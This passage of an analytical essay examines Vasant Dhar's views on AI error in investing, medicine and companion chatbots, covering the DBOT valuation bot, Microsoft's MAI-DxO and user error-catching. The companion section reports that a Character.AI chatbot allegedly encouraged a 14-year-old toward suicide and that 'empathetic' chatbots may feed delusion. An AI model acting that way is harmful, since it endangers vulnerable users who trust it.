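Suppose a company's sales grow from $100 to $110, its margin is 10% and its tax rate is 25%. It then earns $8.25 after tax. If each dollar of capital supports $2 of sales, the extra $10 of sales requires $5 of investment, which leaves $3.25. If each dollar supports only $1 of sales, the company has to invest $10 and is $1.75 short. The spreadsheet discounts each future year's cash flow at the cost of capital, because money later is worth less than money now, and adds up the results.

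A supervising model selects which of the others to use next and keeps revising the inputs until the estimate settles. Another model then writes the report, and it can read the inputs but can't change them. The process takes a few minutes, so DBOT can value every company in the S&P 500 in a day.

### What one report on BYD shows

Dhar and Sedoc evaluate DBOT mainly through Damodaran's comments on a single report, which it wrote about BYD on November 4, 2024. DBOT valued the carmaker at about 420 a share, against a market price of about 254, which made the shares a clear buy. Damodaran called the report "for the most part, well done" but too long. He would have started from questions that it didn't develop, such as the Chinese government's future role and whether BYD would end up confined to the cheap end of the market. Dhar and Sedoc concede that DBOT can't yet raise such questions by itself.

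They also report that DBOT's valuations of BYD stayed stable for a month and that the share price later rose. A rise in one share is little evidence of how the next bet would turn out. In *The AI Bogeyman is coming*, Damodaran recalls that in 2024 Dhar proposed a broader test, comparing the bot's valuations with those of the best students in Damodaran's class.

The researchers stress that DBOT is stable enough to back-test (test on past data), but they give no back-test results. Using a language model also makes back-testing harder. If its training text runs to 2024, that text may include what later happened to a company the model is supposed to value as of 2021.

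Dhar and Sedoc found no errors in the BYD report, but it appears to contain a large one. DBOT divided the value of BYD's equity, about 462 billion yuan, by 1.098 billion shares, which was only the number listed in Hong Kong. (The report labels the amounts as dollars, but BYD's revenue shows that they are yuan.) BYD had about 1.8 billion more shares in Shenzhen. Dividing by all 2.9 billion gives about 159 yuan a share, well below the market price, so the same analysis would have pointed to selling.

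DBOT's table of alternative scenarios couldn't reveal this mistake because it varied only sales growth and operating margin. Repeating the valuation with the same wrong share count would have produced the same wrong answer. Grounding makes an error like this possible to find because the number is in the report, but somebody still has to check it.

### Who is right about SpaceX?

DBOT and Damodaran, whom it imitates, reached very different values for SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI. Dhar told MarketWatch that the June 2026 public offering valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, while Damodaran valued it at about $1.2 trillion and DBOT at about $600 billion. He said that the bot's analysis found too much uncertainty in the AI business, which needs massive spending with an unclear payoff, and that Damodaran accepted the company's numbers more readily.

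That explanation doesn't fit Damodaran's published valuation very well. Damodaran, in *To Trillion(s) and Beyond*, arrived at $1.22 trillion before SpaceX had published its prospectus, and he warned readers to expect "hype" in it. He built the figure from his own forecasts for 2036, which imply the following operating profits:

| Business | SpaceX's sales in 2036 | Operating margin | Operating profit |
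|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launches | $70 billion | 40% | $28 billion |
| Satellite internet | $120 billion | 60% | $72 billion |
| AI | $80 billion | 50% | $40 billion |
| Possible new businesses | $50 billion | 30% | $15 billion |

AI accounts for about a quarter of the total profit of $155 billion. Removing it wouldn't come close to halving the valuation, so DBOT must have projected heavy losses in AI or differed from Damodaran's valuation in some other way. A higher cost of capital could halve the valuation. If a company's cash flow grows by 4% a year forever, the company is worth 25 times next year's cash flow at Damodaran's 8% cost of capital, but only 12.5 times at 12%.

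The disagreement doesn't show who is right, because nobody can observe what SpaceX is truly worth. Damodaran ran 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions, and even a value of $2 trillion fell within their range. In *When Unicorns Fly*, a report for the research firm Morningstar, Owens and Sharma (2026) estimated $780 billion and rated their uncertainty "very high". Their estimate is closer to DBOT's, but it is also a forecast. The shares soared after the offering, according to ABC News' *SpaceX stock has soared above its IPO price. Here's why* (2026), and El-Balad's *SPCX Stock* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.9 trillion in early December. Anyone who sold on DBOT's advice would have missed that rise, but six months of trading can't disprove a valuation based on decades of cash flows.

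The case does show that DBOT imitates Damodaran imperfectly, since a bot that arrives at half his figure isn't reasoning quite as he does, even if its answer turns out to be better.

### When everyone asks the same model

Dhar's main worry about AI in markets is that investors will share the same errors. He told MarketWatch that if many investors act on the same signal from the same model, they create "herding", and the shock is bigger when the model is wrong. He thinks markets are "not even close" to this yet. In *What Does it Mean to Be Human?*, he expects DBOT to affect analysts more obviously, since they could use it to work through scenarios such as new tariffs for every company in the S&P 500.

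When investors all follow one model, their mistakes no longer cancel out, even if the model is as accurate as they are. Suppose 100 investors each have a 48% chance of being wrong about a share. If they judge independently, usually about 48 of them will be wrong, and the chance that 60 or more will be wrong is only about 1%. If they all follow one model with the same error rate, there is a 48% chance that all 100 will be wrong.

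Dhar wants a model to give stable answers so that people can test it, but this conflicts with another of his aims, because stable answers also lead its users to buy and sell the same shares. DBOT reduces the problem to the extent that its users change the assumptions themselves, which Dhar encourages.

### A doctor with AI, not AI alone

In medicine, the error that matters to Dhar is a wrong or missed diagnosis. He told Baker that he isn't willing to accept the consequences if an algorithm misses a cancer. In the same interview, he said doctors will have to use AI because he sees "no other alternative", though patients may still want a human touch.

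The safeguard Dhar has in mind is better records, like the ones he wished for in his own case. He said doctors don't have them because they are too hurried to keep score. With records of 13,970 similar patients, a number he gave as an illustration, the margin of error on an outcome rate of 20% would be less than one percentage point. But such records show what happened under the treatments doctors chose, and doctors often treat sicker patients more aggressively, so the records would be more useful for predicting what will happen to Dhar than for choosing his treatment.

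Microsoft has since tested how well AI diagnoses without a doctor. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses language models to play a panel of doctors who debate a case. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it decides what to ask the patient, which tests to order and how to interpret the results, revising its hypotheses as it goes. For an early version of the research, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the team turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations that reveal information only on request. In that version, the panel method, a fixed procedure like DBOT's, raised the accuracy of various companies' models by an average of 11 percentage points.

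The final study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives MAI-DxO's accuracy on the *New England Journal* cases as 83%, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Park (2026) notes in the Korean news report *Better Than a Doctor* that without reference materials, the physicians got 22% of the hardest cases right.

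These large gaps weaken the case for preferring an unaided generalist, but they don't show that patients would do better. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that a simulation can't establish that. Microsoft plans a hospital study. Park also relays a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams, not generalists, would normally handle such hard cases.

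The *New England Journal* cases also can't measure how often a system raises false alarms, because every patient in them has a puzzling illness. Suppose a system detects 83% of people with a disease that affects one in 1,000, and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it would find 83 of the 100 who are ill and raise nearly 5,000 false alarms.

Evidence on the early stage of a case is mixed. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, found that models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate list of conditions that might explain the symptoms, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed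 physicians, including on real emergency cases, and recommends such models for second opinions when information is limited. Both findings can hold because the first study compared models with a medical manual and the second compared them with physicians, and a model can fall short of the manual while still outperforming a doctor.

A health service could also hand over decisions in stages. For example, it could let an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI could choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so each error would do little harm. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

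Even if the physician finds no errors in the pilot's first 100 patients, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without an error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%, which may be good enough for acne cream. Dhar's sloping frontier implies that a treatment whose errors could kill would need far more supervised cases before anyone relaxed the checks.

### Companions without a duty of care

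Dhar worries that children aged 10 to 16 who use a chatbot for emotional support may believe it cares about them. He told Baker that the potential harm is like that of social media "on steroids". This mistaken belief about the relationship matters more here than factual errors do. A conversation can go wrong over months even if a tester would not mark any single reply as an error, so it is hard to say what the predictability axis would measure.

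His example was Sewell Setzer III, whose name is wrong in the podcast's transcript. Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Dhar said the boy thought the chatbot was encouraging him to end his life so that they could share a home. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to his death.

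In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, go ahead, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it, along with other families' suits, on undisclosed terms, so no trial decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death or what its maker owed him.

Dhar wants AI to have something like the duty of care that therapists and physicians have. In December 2025 he said that "none of this exists in AI", which was a little too strong. SB 243, a law California passed that October, requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. It also lets people harmed by violations sue.

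Dhar would have regulators mostly avoid banning products in advance, for fear of hampering innovation, and instead make companies liable when their products do harm. Liability puts some of the cost of an error on the company that can prevent it. This liability matters for companion chatbots because the features that attract users may also endanger them. Acronym's author, who has reported on the subject, argues that chatbots with more "so-called empathy" raise the risk of delusional thinking.

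But liability works only if someone can prove that the product caused the harm, which is difficult when the user was already unwell. It also comes too late for the person who died. A duty of care would apply earlier, requiring a company to look for signs of danger and respond to them. For children, the case for such a duty is stronger than the case for acting after the harm, which Dhar generally prefers.

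### Can the user catch the error?

Dhar's map has no place for one thing that matters in all three fields, which is whether the user can spot an error before acting on it. A trading algorithm places its trade and a driverless car turns the wheel, so their errors take effect at once. Advice from a language model does harm only if somebody follows it:

expected harm = error rate × share of errors the user misses × cost per error

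If a model writes faulty software 20% of the time, but automatic tests catch 95% of the faults, only 1% of its programs cause trouble. A health chatbot that is wrong 3% of the time is far more accurate, but if users notice none of its errors, it misleads them three times as often as the software causes trouble.

Dhar could reply that the map should show the model and its user together and count only the errors the user misses. That would keep his two axes, but the same model would have a different position for each user. A doctor can question a suggested diagnosis or order another test, while a patient at home may have no way to check it. A lonely teenager who believes a chatbot loves him has little reason to look for a mistake.

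Elsewhere, Dhar recognises that the user's skill matters. He told Baker that AI will divide people into those who can evaluate its answers and those who use it as a crutch. According to the notes from Using AI at Work, he thinks deep knowledge of a field is becoming more valuable. Dhar and Sedoc also got DBOT to write convincing bullish and bearish reports on BYD from the same numbers, and they warn that ordinary investors may trust such reports too much. The share count suggests that experts can miss errors too.

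Better models won't necessarily solve this, because people may check less as they trust a model more. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 5% but its users catch only 50% of the errors instead of 80%, the share of answers that mislead them rises from 2% to 2.5%.
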